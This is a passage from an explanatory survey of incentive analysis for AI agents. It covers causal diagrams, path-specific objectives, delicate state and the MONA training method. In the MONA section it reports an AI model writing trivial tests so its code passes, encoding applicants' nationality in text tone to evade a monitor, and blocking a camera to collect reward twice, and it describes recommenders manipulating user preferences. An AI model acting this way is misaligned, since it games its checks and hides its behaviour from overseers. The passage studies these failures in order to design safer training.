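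Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help, because its advice changed once help was certain.

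A less comfortable case involved French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them on request, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named them, or that the new sentence may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. It is hard to change one fact in a language model's prompt without changing something else that might affect the answer.

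### Harm that the agent foresees

Lawyers recognise a wider kind of intent, called oblique or indirect intent. Someone who plants a bomb on their own aeroplane to collect the insurance may have no wish to kill the people on board, yet be almost certain that they will die. Ashton (2021) shows that neither the 2015 definition nor the 2018 one implies that the owner directly intended the deaths, and extends both with a definition of oblique intent.

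In this case, the owner's regret about the deaths also has the odd effect of creating an instrumental control incentive on them. Let P be 1 if the insurer pays and S be 1 if the passengers die, with both equal to D. If the owner cares only about money, let U = 2P. The owner then has an incentive on the payment but not on the deaths, because they don't affect the owner's utility. If the owner also regrets the deaths, though not enough to give up the plan, let U = 2P − S. The owner still plants the bomb, for a utility of 1, but would get 2 if the passengers lived, so the owner now has an instrumental control incentive on the deaths as well.

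The formula counts the deaths only if the owner minds them. Whether or not the owner minds, neither additive nor subtractive intent covers the deaths, because the payment alone accounts for the choice to plant the bomb. If the baseline is not planting the bomb and the threshold is below 1, there is an impact incentive on the deaths in both cases.

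## When the effect can be estimated from data

In the examples so far, the modeller has supplied every function and probability. An auditor of a real recommender has logs, and perhaps permission to run a trial. Either the logs or a trial may be enough to find the optimal policy, which depends only on the average clicks under each kind of post. If the diagram has no path from the decision through X to the utility, the auditor can rule out an incentive on X without any data.

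U_{X_d} is hard to estimate because it combines what happens under two decisions in a single case. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) formalize this obstacle in *Counterfactual Realizability* by assuming that a unit, such as one patient in a trial, can go through each causal mechanism at most once. A patient who takes a drug and then an antidote may have developed a tolerance, so testing her again may not show how she would have responded the first time.

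In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. We can answer association questions from logs, such as how often users who saw political posts clicked. We can answer intervention questions with randomised trials, such as how often users would click if the site showed everyone political posts. U_{X_d} is a counterfactual quantity, so questions about it are at the third level.

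Data from the lower levels can still determine the effect's average in some models. A quantity is identifiable from some data if every model that has the same diagram and produces the same data gives it the same value. If two such models give it different values, more data of the same kind won't determine which value is correct.

### The mediation formula

In the favourable case, the only arrows are D → X, X → U and D → U, and the noise variables are independent. Suppose the policy always chooses d*, and let U_{d*,x} be the utility when the decision is d* and X is set to x. Splitting the cases by the value of X_d gives

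E[U_{X_d}] = Σ_x E[U_{d*,x} | X_d = x] × Pr(X_d = x)

Once D and X are both fixed, U_{d*,x} varies only with the noise in U, while X_d varies only with the noise in X. These are independent, so knowing X_d tells us nothing about U_{d*,x}, and we can drop the condition. Nothing else affects two of the variables at once, so setting D and X has the same average result as observing them:

E[U_{X_d}] = Σ_x E[U | D = d*, X = x] × Pr(X = x | D = d)

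Researchers call this the mediation formula. Every term on the right is an ordinary average or frequency. In the recommender, users who saw political posts click 6 times on average if they are polarised and 2 times if they aren't. Among users who saw apolitical posts, 20 per cent are polarised. So

E[U_{O_0}] = 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8

which is the number we got earlier by running the model twice.

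The click averages and the opinion shares come from different groups of users, so the data must include both kinds of post. A program that has settled on its optimal policy shows only political posts, so its recent logs would contain no data on the opinions of users shown apolitical posts. The auditor would need older logs or a trial.

The formula fails if something unmeasured affects both opinion and clicks. Suppose half of all users are in a bad mood, which reduces their clicks and makes polarisation more likely. After apolitical posts, 10 per cent of users in a good mood and 30 per cent of those in a bad mood are polarised. After political posts, the shares are 70 and 90 per cent. Expected clicks are 4 + 4O − D for users in a good mood and 2 + 4O − D for those in a bad mood. All the earlier averages are unchanged, and E[U_{O_0}] is still 2.8.

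An auditor who didn't record mood would find that users who saw political posts click 5.875 times on average if polarised and 2.5 times if not. The second number is too high because three-quarters of the users who stay unpolarised after political posts are in a good mood. The formula would give 0.2 × 5.875 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.175. Assigning posts at random wouldn't correct the error, because mood would still affect both opinion and clicks.

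Measuring mood does correct it. The auditor applies the formula within each mood, which gives 3.4 clicks for good moods and 2.2 for bad ones, and averages the results to get 2.8. Pearl proves that this kind of adjustment works if U_{d*,x} and X_d are independent given the measured variables and the decision affects none of those variables.

That independence involves two different decisions, because it means that a user's clicks under political posts, with her opinion held at some value, are independent of the opinion she would have formed under apolitical ones. No trial can check this, even one that could set opinions as well as posts, because we can never observe both for the same user. In a structural causal model it follows from independent noise, so an analyst who assumes independent noise has already accepted it.

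### The recanting witness

Now suppose the variable affecting both opinion and clicks is the time T a user spends on the site, and that posts affect T. This is the larger diagram from the discussion of which paths run through X. In U_{O_d}, the user's opinion responds to the time she would have spent under apolitical posts, while her clicks respond to the time she spends under political ones. Averaging within each value of T no longer works, because each user has two values of T and the calculation depends on their joint distribution.

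Pearl noticed in 2001 that a path-specific effect in a diagram like this one was not identifiable, and left it to "inquisitive readers" to find the general rule. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found it. Call an arrow live if the effect in question may travel along it, and blocked otherwise. A recanting witness is a variable W, other than the decision, that meets three conditions:

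- a path of live arrows leads from the decision to W
- a path of live arrows leads from W to the outcome
- another path leads from W to the outcome and contains a blocked arrow

If there is a recanting witness, the effect is not identifiable, even from the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the diagram. If there isn't one and the noise variables are independent, the effect is identifiable. W is called a recanting witness because it responds to one decision along one path and to another decision along the other, like a witness who changes their story. For U_{X_d}, a recanting witness is any variable that the decision affects and that affects the utility both through X and along a path that avoids X.

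Avin and colleagues illustrate the rule with AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for pneumonia and painkillers for headaches. A researcher might ask how patients on AZT would fare if they took the same antibiotics they would have taken without it. This question can't be answered from data because pneumonia is a recanting witness, affecting survival both directly and through antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered from data, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

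Farquhar and colleagues restate the theorem with its condition reversed, saying that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable. This must be a slip, because they then give a variable of this kind in their own diagram as an example of the difficulty.

That diagram shows an agent acting over several time steps. Its first action changes the state of the world, which affects both the later reward and the part of the world that the designers want the agent to leave alone. The state is therefore a recanting witness. Since most multi-step tasks have a similar structure, the favourable case is largely limited to single decisions.

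### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

A constructed illustration shows what goes wrong. A restaurant chooses between an old menu, D = 0, and a new one, D = 1, which is slightly cheaper to print. W is the dish a guest orders, with 1 for fish and 0 for meat. X is the wine the waiter brings, with 1 for white and 0 for red, and the waiter always matches it to the dish. The restaurant values a match at 1 and the saving on printing at 0.1:

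X = W

U = 1 if X = W and 0 otherwise, plus 0.1D

In model A, a fair coin toss decides each guest's order, and the menu has no effect. In model B, a fair coin toss also decides the order, but the new menu reverses the result, so every guest would order the other dish if given the other menu.

In both models, half of the guests order fish from either menu. If the manager tells waiters to pour only white, half of the guests get a match in both models, with either menu. Telling guests what to order also gives the same results in both models. No experiment on these variables, alone or in combination, distinguishes A from B. The new menu is optimal in both, since it earns 1.1 and the old one earns 1.

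Suppose only the wine responds as though the restaurant had used the old menu. In model A, the guest would have ordered the same dish, so the wine still matches and the utility is 1.1. In model B, the guest would have ordered the other dish, so the wine never matches and the utility is 0.1. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on the wine only in model B.

Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with a similar pair of models. In both, an intermediate variable equals 1 in two-thirds of cases under one treatment and in one-third under the other. Switching treatments changes the variable in every case in the first model but in only a third of cases in the second. They then add an outcome that depends on this variable along two routes, only one of which responds to the change in treatment. The outcome has probability 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second.

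One solution is to ask about a larger set of variables. In the restaurant example, if dish and wine both respond as though the menu were the old one, they still match, so the utility is 1.1 in both models and there is no incentive on the pair. More generally, if the analyst adds every witness to the set and the noise is independent, the effect through the whole set is identifiable. However, the answer is less specific. An incentive on the pair of time and opinion might come entirely from time, so the auditor wouldn't know whether the recommender was using polarisation.

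### Simulators and split signals

Someone who has the functions can run them twice with the same noise. For example, if an agent plays a video game, an engineer can start both runs from the same random seed. The game is the agent's environment, so the result is exact.

A simulator built to imitate something else is less reliable. Two restaurant simulators, one built like model A and the other like model B, would fit the same data equally well but lead to opposite conclusions. The simulator has to be right about individual cases, and the data can't confirm that it is.

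Language models are an intermediate case. They choose each piece of text at random according to calculated probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) rewrites this choice as a fixed function of those probabilities and some separate random numbers. It also shows how to infer the random numbers behind an existing text, so that an altered model can reuse them to generate a counterfactual text. But other functions would produce the same probabilities and different counterfactuals, so using this function is an additional assumption unless the system actually samples this way.

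Sometimes an experimenter can send different values of a variable along different arrows in a causal diagram. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe a camera system that issues speeding tickets. Auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours directly, and not only because colour affects how people drive. They can edit the footage to show a red car while keeping the driver's speed as it was in her blue one. This lets them observe a nested counterfactual in a physical experiment. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), a later paper, Raghavan and Bareinboim point out that this method works even if unrecorded obstacles on the road affect both speed and tickets, in which case an ordinary trial would fail.

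There is no obvious equivalent for the recommender, because nobody can edit a post so that one version affects a user's opinion and another affects her clicks. In the restaurant, the manager could tell the waiter the wrong dish. But to tell him what this guest would have ordered from the old menu, the manager would need her to order twice without the first order affecting the second. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) similarly describes the obstacle as the need for a second version of the same variable.

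Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that this limit is general. Without assumptions about the form of the functions, some counterfactual quantities cannot be identified from any experimental data, even if experimenters could send a separate signal along every arrow.

### Assumptions and bounds

An analyst can still add assumptions. In the restaurant, let q be the share of guests who would have ordered differently from the old menu. The wine fails to match for exactly those guests, so

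E[U_{X_0}] = 1.1 − q

Trials show how many guests order fish from each menu, but not q. If half the guests order fish whichever menu they get, q could be anything from 0, as in model A, to 1, as in model B.

Suppose instead that 50 per cent order fish from the old menu and 70 per cent from the new one. At least 20 per cent of guests must then respond to the menu. The two shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent must order fish from both, and q is at most 0.8.

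The analyst might assume that what a guest would order from one menu is independent of what she would order from the other. This cross-world independence assumption makes q equal to 0.5 in both situations. Or the analyst might assume that the new menu never moves anyone from fish to meat, which is a monotonicity assumption.

| Assumption | E[U_{X_0}] if 50% order fish from either menu | E[U_{X_0}] if 50% order fish from the old menu and 70% from the new |
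|---|---|---|
| None | between 0.1 and 1.1 | between 0.3 and 0.9 |
| Orders from the two menus are independent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The new menu moves nobody from fish to meat | 1.1 | 0.9 |

In the middle column, there is an incentive if we assume independence but not if we assume monotonicity, and no trial can show which assumption is right. Every value in the last column is below 1.1, so there is an incentive on the wine whatever the analyst assumes about individual guests. Bounds can therefore show whether there is an incentive even when they leave its size uncertain.

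*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats trials and assumptions as alternative ways to narrow such bounds, and labels which is which. In one example, assuming that physical activity never causes diabetes tightens the bounds, but the paper labels this an assumption because no trial could measure the quantity involved. An analyst who relies on monotonicity needs reasons for it from outside the data. For example, a vaccine plausibly never causes the disease it prevents, but it is much less plausible that political posts never calm anyone down.

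Assumptions about the form of the functions can also help. Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects can be identifiable in linear models despite a recanting witness. In the recommender, the auditor doesn't need to know which users' opinions changed if polarisation adds four clicks regardless of the posts and how long the user stays. The loss through opinion is then four times the fall in the share of polarised users, including any fall that comes through time on the site. This fails if polarisation adds more clicks for users who stay longer, because the auditor would then need to know whether the users whose opinions changed were the ones who stayed longer.

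### Substitutes for the natural effect

Researchers in mediation analysis often replace the natural indirect effect with one they can estimate when there is a witness, commonly the randomised interventional effect. The analyst gives each unit a value drawn at random from the distribution that X has under d, instead of the value of X that the unit itself would have had under d.

In the restaurant, this amounts to serving each guest the wine of a randomly chosen guest who ordered from the old menu. When half of all guests order fish from either menu, the wine matches half the time, and the utility under the new menu is 0.6 in both models. Serving wines at random from guests with the *new* menu also gives 0.6. The fall from 1.1 therefore comes from mixing up the wines, not from the change of menu, and is not evidence of an incentive. The interventional effect is the difference in utility between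 the two random assignments, which is zero, so it misses the incentive in model B.

Gong and Zhu's version draws fresh noise, which breaks the link between a guest's dish and her wine, so it also gives 0.6 in both models.

The opposite error can occur too. Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, discusses a result that Miles published in 2022: a randomised interventional effect can be nonzero even if the treatment doesn't affect the outcome through X for anyone. For example, let T be 1 if a user reads a post to the end and 0 if she skims it. Everyone skims apolitical posts. Half of all users read political posts to the end and are not polarised, while the other half skim them and are. Clicks are

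U = D + O × T

Political posts are optimal and earn one click from each user. Polarisation adds a click only for users who read to the end, and neither kind of post polarises any of them. If opinion alone responded as though the posts were apolitical, nobody's clicks would change, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion.

Now suppose each user gets an opinion drawn at random from the distribution that political posts produce, with political posts still on the screen. Half of all users are polarised in that distribution, so a quarter both read to the end and receive a polarised opinion, and average clicks are 1.25. Nobody is polarised under apolitical posts, so drawing opinions from that distribution instead gives 1 click. The interventional effect is 0.25, but it doesn't describe any user's actual response. It measures what would happen if opinions were redistributed across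 the population, which might interest a public health official but doesn't explain the program's choice.

Díaz proposes a different substitute that avoids this false positive. It leaves the treatment unchanged but replaces the information that travels along selected arrows with a random draw from the treatment's distribution. In audit studies of discrimination, researchers similarly send employers CVs with randomly chosen names, which changes what an employer learns about an applicant without changing the applicant. Díaz proves that the resulting measure is zero whenever no mechanism operates along the path in question.

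This measures how strongly the outcome depends on the treatment along that path, across the treatments that units actually receive, rather than comparing one chosen decision with another. If a recommender always shows political posts, a random draw from its choices is also always political posts, so replacing the decision with the draw changes nothing. An auditor would need data from a period when the posts varied, and the result would describe that period's mix of posts, not the optimal policy.

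## Training objectives that remove the incentive

An auditor has to work out whether a finished recommender gains clicks by changing users' opinions, but its developers can choose a reward that changed opinions can't increase. A recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion only if the posts it shows affect opinion and opinion affects the reward. Carey and colleagues point out that designers can do little about how people react to what they read but can change the reward.

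Everitt and colleagues' redesign rewards the program for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The prediction comes from a model of the user's original opinions, so later changes in her opinions can't affect it. They add that the program still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it still tries to find posts she would like.

The running example has no separate variable for original opinions, so we use O_0, the opinion a user would have after seeing apolitical posts. The score for decision d is then E[U(d, O_0)], which is 3.8 for apolitical posts and, as before, 2.8 for political ones, so the program now shows apolitical posts. With this redesign, the website gets 3.8 clicks per user instead of 5.2.

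The prediction is hard to get right. A user who has read ten political posts may click on the eleventh because of the first ten, and a model trained on her clicks would count that as her natural taste. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained by showing each user a single post. Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar agent designs, doubted both ideas because posts aren't independent in practice and one post per user leaves little data to learn from. A site would also need a good model of each person's original opinions. If it builds one by pooling the clicks of similar users, it can't easily separate the opinions they started with from the ones its posts gave them.

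### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues turn this redesign into a general method. They call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate action can easily cause harm through it). Political beliefs are their standard example.

A state might be subtle for any of five reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank its values, as with political views. Designers may not trust themselves to write down a ranking even if one exists. The reward may be unenforceable. For example, if the delicate state is the hardware that computes the reward, an agent that tampers with it can also remove the punishment for tampering. The law may forbid the reward, since rewarding an agent for moving a market price could be market manipulation. Or designers may want to keep roles separate, for example when another system relies on a measure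 of the agent's performance.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function doesn't remove the incentive to control it. The original recommender is rewarded only for clicks, but it still has an incentive to influence opinions because clicks depend on them.

Let Z be the delicate state and d* a default action. For a single decision, the path-specific objective gives each decision d the score

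E[U(d, Z_{d*})]

This is the utility of choosing d if Z responded as though the agent had chosen d*. Subtracting E[U_{d*}], which is the same for every d, gives the natural direct effect of switching from d* to d. The agent therefore maximises only the part of its effect on utility that doesn't go through Z.

For a task with many steps, the objective must also assume a policy for the agent's later actions at each step, which turns the step into a single decision. It must cut every arrow into later values of Z from the agent's actions or from the rest of the state (which Farquhar and colleagues call the robust state). Arrows out of Z stay in place, so a recommender can still adapt its posts to a user's tastes.

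An agent that is optimal for this objective is optimal in the altered diagram. That diagram has no path from the agent's action to Z, so the agent can't have an instrumental control incentive on Z. The objective doesn't change the causal links in the real world, so the agent may still change Z as a side effect. Unlike an impact penalty, the objective also gives the agent no reason to keep Z constant.

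### Choosing the default

The designer has to choose the default and estimate how Z would develop under it. Experiments generally can't identify this effect over several steps, so the designer needs a simulator or extra assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues propose three baselines.

| Baseline | Value given to the delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The value it would reach if a trusted policy were acting | A good simulator of the whole system |
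| State | The value that a fixed rule predicts from the previous state | Knowledge of how the state usually changes |
| Fixed | Its present value, held constant | A record of that value, and little expected change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. Using the agent's own policy as the default would bring back ordinary training. A poor estimate of Z can make the agent behave badly, but it doesn't restore the incentive as long as the agent's action doesn't affect the estimate, directly or indirectly.

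It matters a good deal that the default can be trusted. Take the version of the recommender in which polarised users click more only on political posts, so that expected clicks are 3 + 4DO − D. If the default is apolitical posts, political posts score 2.8 and apolitical ones 3, so the program shows apolitical posts. If the default is political posts, the scores are 5.2 and 3, so it shows political posts. The program has no instrumental control incentive on opinion in either case. But with the political default it polarises 60 per cent of its users, and the objective counts the resulting clicks because the default would have polarised the same people.

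Several earlier proposals fit this scheme. The recommender's model of original opinions is a fixed baseline. Current-reward-function optimisation also uses a fixed baseline. The agent judges future states by the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing by altering that function. Counterfactual reward functions use a policy baseline, in which the agent's reward function is the one that would have resulted from some other policy. A similar proposal by Armstrong and co-authors in 2020 uses what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

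In decoupled approval, which Uesato and co-authors proposed in 2020, a supervisor judges a different action from the one the agent takes. An action that corrupts the supervisor's feedback therefore can't raise its own rating. Farquhar and colleagues class this as a policy baseline too, although the default action is another sample from the agent's policy.

In 2020, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tried a looser method called context swapping. They trained a population of recommenders and moved each one to a different group of users at every step, so that a recommender wouldn't immediately benefit from changing its users. But each recommender returned to the same group after a fixed number of steps, so the method weakened the incentive without removing it.

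### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea on a small puzzle. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it. The delicate state is the person's position, which the agent can change by pushing the person into the river. The push gives no reward itself, but it opens the short path.

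An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent's objective uses a fixed baseline, evaluating each plan as if the person were still on the short path. Pushing therefore gains nothing, and the agent takes the long path.

The two agents differ from a third that refuses to use the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also ran a path-specific agent that took a random action 10 per cent of the time. When it accidentally pushed the person in, the person's present position became the river, so the agent took the short path. They judged the results by a reward that the agents never received, which subtracts 11 for pushing the person.

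| Agent | Usual behaviour | Reward | Path-specific score | Reward if pushing costs 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, takes the short path | 10 | – | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long path unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

In a case this simple, the designer could just penalise pushing. The puzzle shows how the objective works, but it doesn't test whether the method helps when the designer can't add such a penalty.

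The other experiment used a recommender simulation from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, small neural networks chose articles for a sample of users and got a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal, so they appeared in the sample more often. All users became slightly more interested in whatever type of article they saw, whether or not they clicked. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. This selection favoured networks that had made their users' tastes more predictable.

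Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they held that a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. They changed the selection score to count clicks under imputed preferences, which they set using one of three baselines. The fixed baseline used the users' starting preferences. The policy baseline used the preferences that a random recommender would have produced. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type grew slightly at every step.

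Over 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy or affecting loyalty. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others, and each added less than 15 per cent to training time. Context swapping looked good early on because it slowed learning, but later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

But preferences still drifted under every baseline, even when the recommendations were completely random, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows each user the same type of article, so it changes their tastes faster than a random one, even if it gains nothing from the change.

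### Stability

The simulation lacks what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A delicate state is stable if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the state is stable.

A program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their work protects that work from accidents but not from an attacker. A secret password would protect it from both. Path-specific objectives suit systems like the first, which withstand accidents but not attacks.

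Whether the running example is stable depends on what drives the clicks. We can compare two versions, again with apolitical posts as the default.

| Expected clicks | Score of apolitical posts | Score of political posts | Choice | Users whose opinions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4O − D | 3.8 | 2.8 | Apolitical | None |
| 3 + O + D | 3.2 | 4.2 | Political | 60% |

In the lower row, users like political posts for their own sake. The program shows the posts only for that reason, yet it polarises exactly as many people as a program trained on actual clicks would. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which the content that most interests a user, given her current view of the world, would also radicalise her.

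A single example can show that a state is unstable, but "Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" offers no general way to prove that one is stable. Stability is a matter of degree and depends on the facts of each case. The paper considers it more plausible for things that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand pressure from many sides. It suggests that political preferences may belong to the second group, since many people and organisations already try to change them. That is optimistic when a recommender picks most of what a person reads.

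The earlier proposals need stability just as much. Farquhar and colleagues say that previous work had not acknowledged this.

### When two variables always change together

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a different objection in 2021. Even if the designer imputes the right opinions, the program still has to predict what users would do with them, and it may have no data on that.

One example is a mobile game that sells weapons. A program picks an opponent for each new player and is rewarded when the player spends money afterwards. A known trick is to match her with a stronger player who has an expensive weapon. She loses, blames her weapon and buys the expensive one. To stop this, the designers instead reward the program for the purchases she would make if her ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

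Suppose the game sells a plain longsword for 2 and a flashy mace for 10. The player knows at the start that they are equally good. If her opponent uses the longsword, she learns how to fight with swords, her ranking of the weapons stays the same, and she buys the cheaper one. If her opponent uses the mace, she learns how to fight with maces, comes to think the mace is better, and buys it.

| Opponent's weapon | What she learns to use | Her ranking | What she spends |
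|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Unchanged | 2 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | 10 |
| Mace | Mace | Unchanged | No data |

The redesigned reward depends on the number in the last row, but the combination in that row never occurs, and two explanations fit every purchase the program has observed. If her ranking determines what she buys, the number is 2 and the program has no reason to choose the mace. If her skill determines it, the number is 10 and the program chooses the mace, as it did before the redesign.

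The redesign would work if the expensive weapon in Armstrong and Gorman's example were a flashy sword. The player would learn the same skills from either opponent and only her ranking would differ, so the program could not attribute the sale to any other variable.

More varied data may not help much. Even if a few players see the mace without changing their ranking, they may be unusual, like an artist who never notices how strong a weapon is and buys the mace for its looks. The program would then choose everyone's opponents based on what these unusual players buy.

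Everitt agreed that an agent without the incentive may still influence a variable, especially if that variable and the utility are statistically dependent. He thought the concept captured an agent's instrumental goals, and he and his co-authors added "instrumental" to its name because of this exchange. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than side effects, because the program can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player's ranking.

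Each of them is right about a different case. If skill determines purchases, the change in ranking is a side effect, as Everitt's reply implies. If ranking determines purchases but the program attributes them to skill, the program has learned the wrong function for purchases. It then has an incentive to control skill, and the only way it can produce the profitable skill also changes the ranking. Under the definition, the program's own model contains no incentive to control ranking, but the program treats the player as before. Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive means little if other variables act as "proxies" for the protected one.

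The designers could declare both skill and ranking delicate. The program would then predict the same purchases for either opponent, so it would have no incentive to prefer or avoid the mace. Holtman pointed out that each variable declared delicate leaves the program less able to increase sales. If the designers declared enough of them delicate, it would be simpler to pick opponents at random.

Holtman also gave an example of what the redesign does achieve. A site lines up five posts, and the user reaches each one by clicking a link at the end of the previous post. If she doesn't click, she leaves. She clicks links to cat posts half the time. She clicks her first link to a panda post only 40 per cent of the time, but once she has read one, she loves pandas and clicks every panda link after it.

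| Five posts about | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if her opinion never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2 | 0.66 |

A program trained on actual clicks shows the reader pandas, accepting fewer clicks at first in order to change what she likes. The redesigned program shows her cats. Holtman described this as a kind of short-sightedness, because the program passes up chances to gain clicks by changing opinions. The redesign doesn't fully protect the reader, because if every available post changes her opinions, they will change regardless of the program's objective.

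### Inferring preferences from behaviour

All these objectives need estimates of preferences that nobody can observe directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) learn such estimates from records of what users saw and chose.

They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers that determines how much she would enjoy each item. They assume a known choice rule, in which users pick items at random but are more likely to pick those they would enjoy more. They then train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from her history, so that the estimates, combined with the choice rule, predict what users actually picked. By feeding the network's simulated choices back in as new history, they can forecast how preferences would develop under a recommender that hasn't been deployed.

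One approach to deciding which changes in a user's preferences are worrying is to compare her preferences with those she would have under "safe shifts". One safe shift is no change from her initial preferences, which corresponds to the fixed baseline. Another is the change that would occur with a random recommender, used as a stand-in for having no recommender, which corresponds to the policy baseline. The training objective adds, with equal weight, the user's engagement as judged by her current preferences, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have had with the random recommender.

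The experiment used simulated users, because nobody knows real users' true preferences. The simulation was designed to reward manipulation by making users with certain preferences choose less randomly. The next table lists average totals over 1,000 simulated users for recommenders trained to maximise long-term reward. Some were trained directly on the simulated users, and others only on the model learned from past choices.

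| Training | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Penalised, on the users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Ordinary, on the learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Penalised, on the learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

Ordinary training produced recommenders that users enjoyed after their preferences had changed but would have disliked at the start. Penalised training reduced engagement somewhat but kept preferences much closer to the safe shifts. It worked nearly as well with the learned model, which is all a real company would have. Real people may not follow the assumed choice rule, though Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates stayed fairly accurate when they made the rule somewhat wrong.

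This method offsets the incentive on preferences but doesn't remove it. One term of the objective is ordinary engagement, which depends on the preferences the recommender has produced. In the running example, suppose the score is actual clicks plus λ times the clicks under apolitical opinions. Political posts score 5.2 + 2.8λ and apolitical ones 3.8 + 3.8λ, so the program stops polarising users once λ exceeds 1.4. But whichever posts it shows, its score would change by 2.4 if users' opinions alone responded as if it had shown the other kind. The incentive is therefore present at every λ. The other two terms in Carroll and colleagues' objective don't fully block the path through preferences either, because they evaluate the items users actually chose, and those choices depend on the changed preferences.

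### Removing incentives on the future

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the concept most directly among later training methods. It is designed to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It especially targets hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one and the supervisor may not notice the connection.

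Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on the reward for that step:

reward for action a in state s = r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

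Farquhar and colleagues state a theorem comparing the instrumental control incentives of ordinary and MONA agents. An ordinary agent has incentives on the states and rewards at the current step and all later ones. A MONA agent has them only at the current step, because later states and rewards don't affect what its training maximises. Strictly, the diagram shows only that the remaining incentives are possible.

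The path-specific objective protects the variables that a designer names. MONA removes the incentive to control anything after the current step, so the designer doesn't have to decide which parts of the future are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues regard the redesigned recommender as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment. A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for example by making a bad action look promising, and the method doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step.

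The MONA paper tests the method in three settings. In one, a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the coding easy. It scored well in training but badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training and better on the thorough tests.

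In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The data rewarded discrimination, because nationality always predicted the right answer while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide it in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

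The remaining setting was a grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored the grid. An agent trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. At intermediate horizons, the hack became more likely as the horizon grew longer.

Whether the hidden signals disappeared depended on where the approval came from. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with an experiment in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task. Its result became the approval for the summary, and the hidden signals came back. The agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it could influence the frozen model's decision, which now determined its reward. In the diagram, the new approval restored a path from the summary through a later decision to the reward.

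MONA also has the drawback that an agent can't learn a brilliant plan its overseer doesn't understand, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts in 2016. Farquhar and colleagues offered the method as preparation for much more capable systems, and didn't recommend it for those of early 2025.

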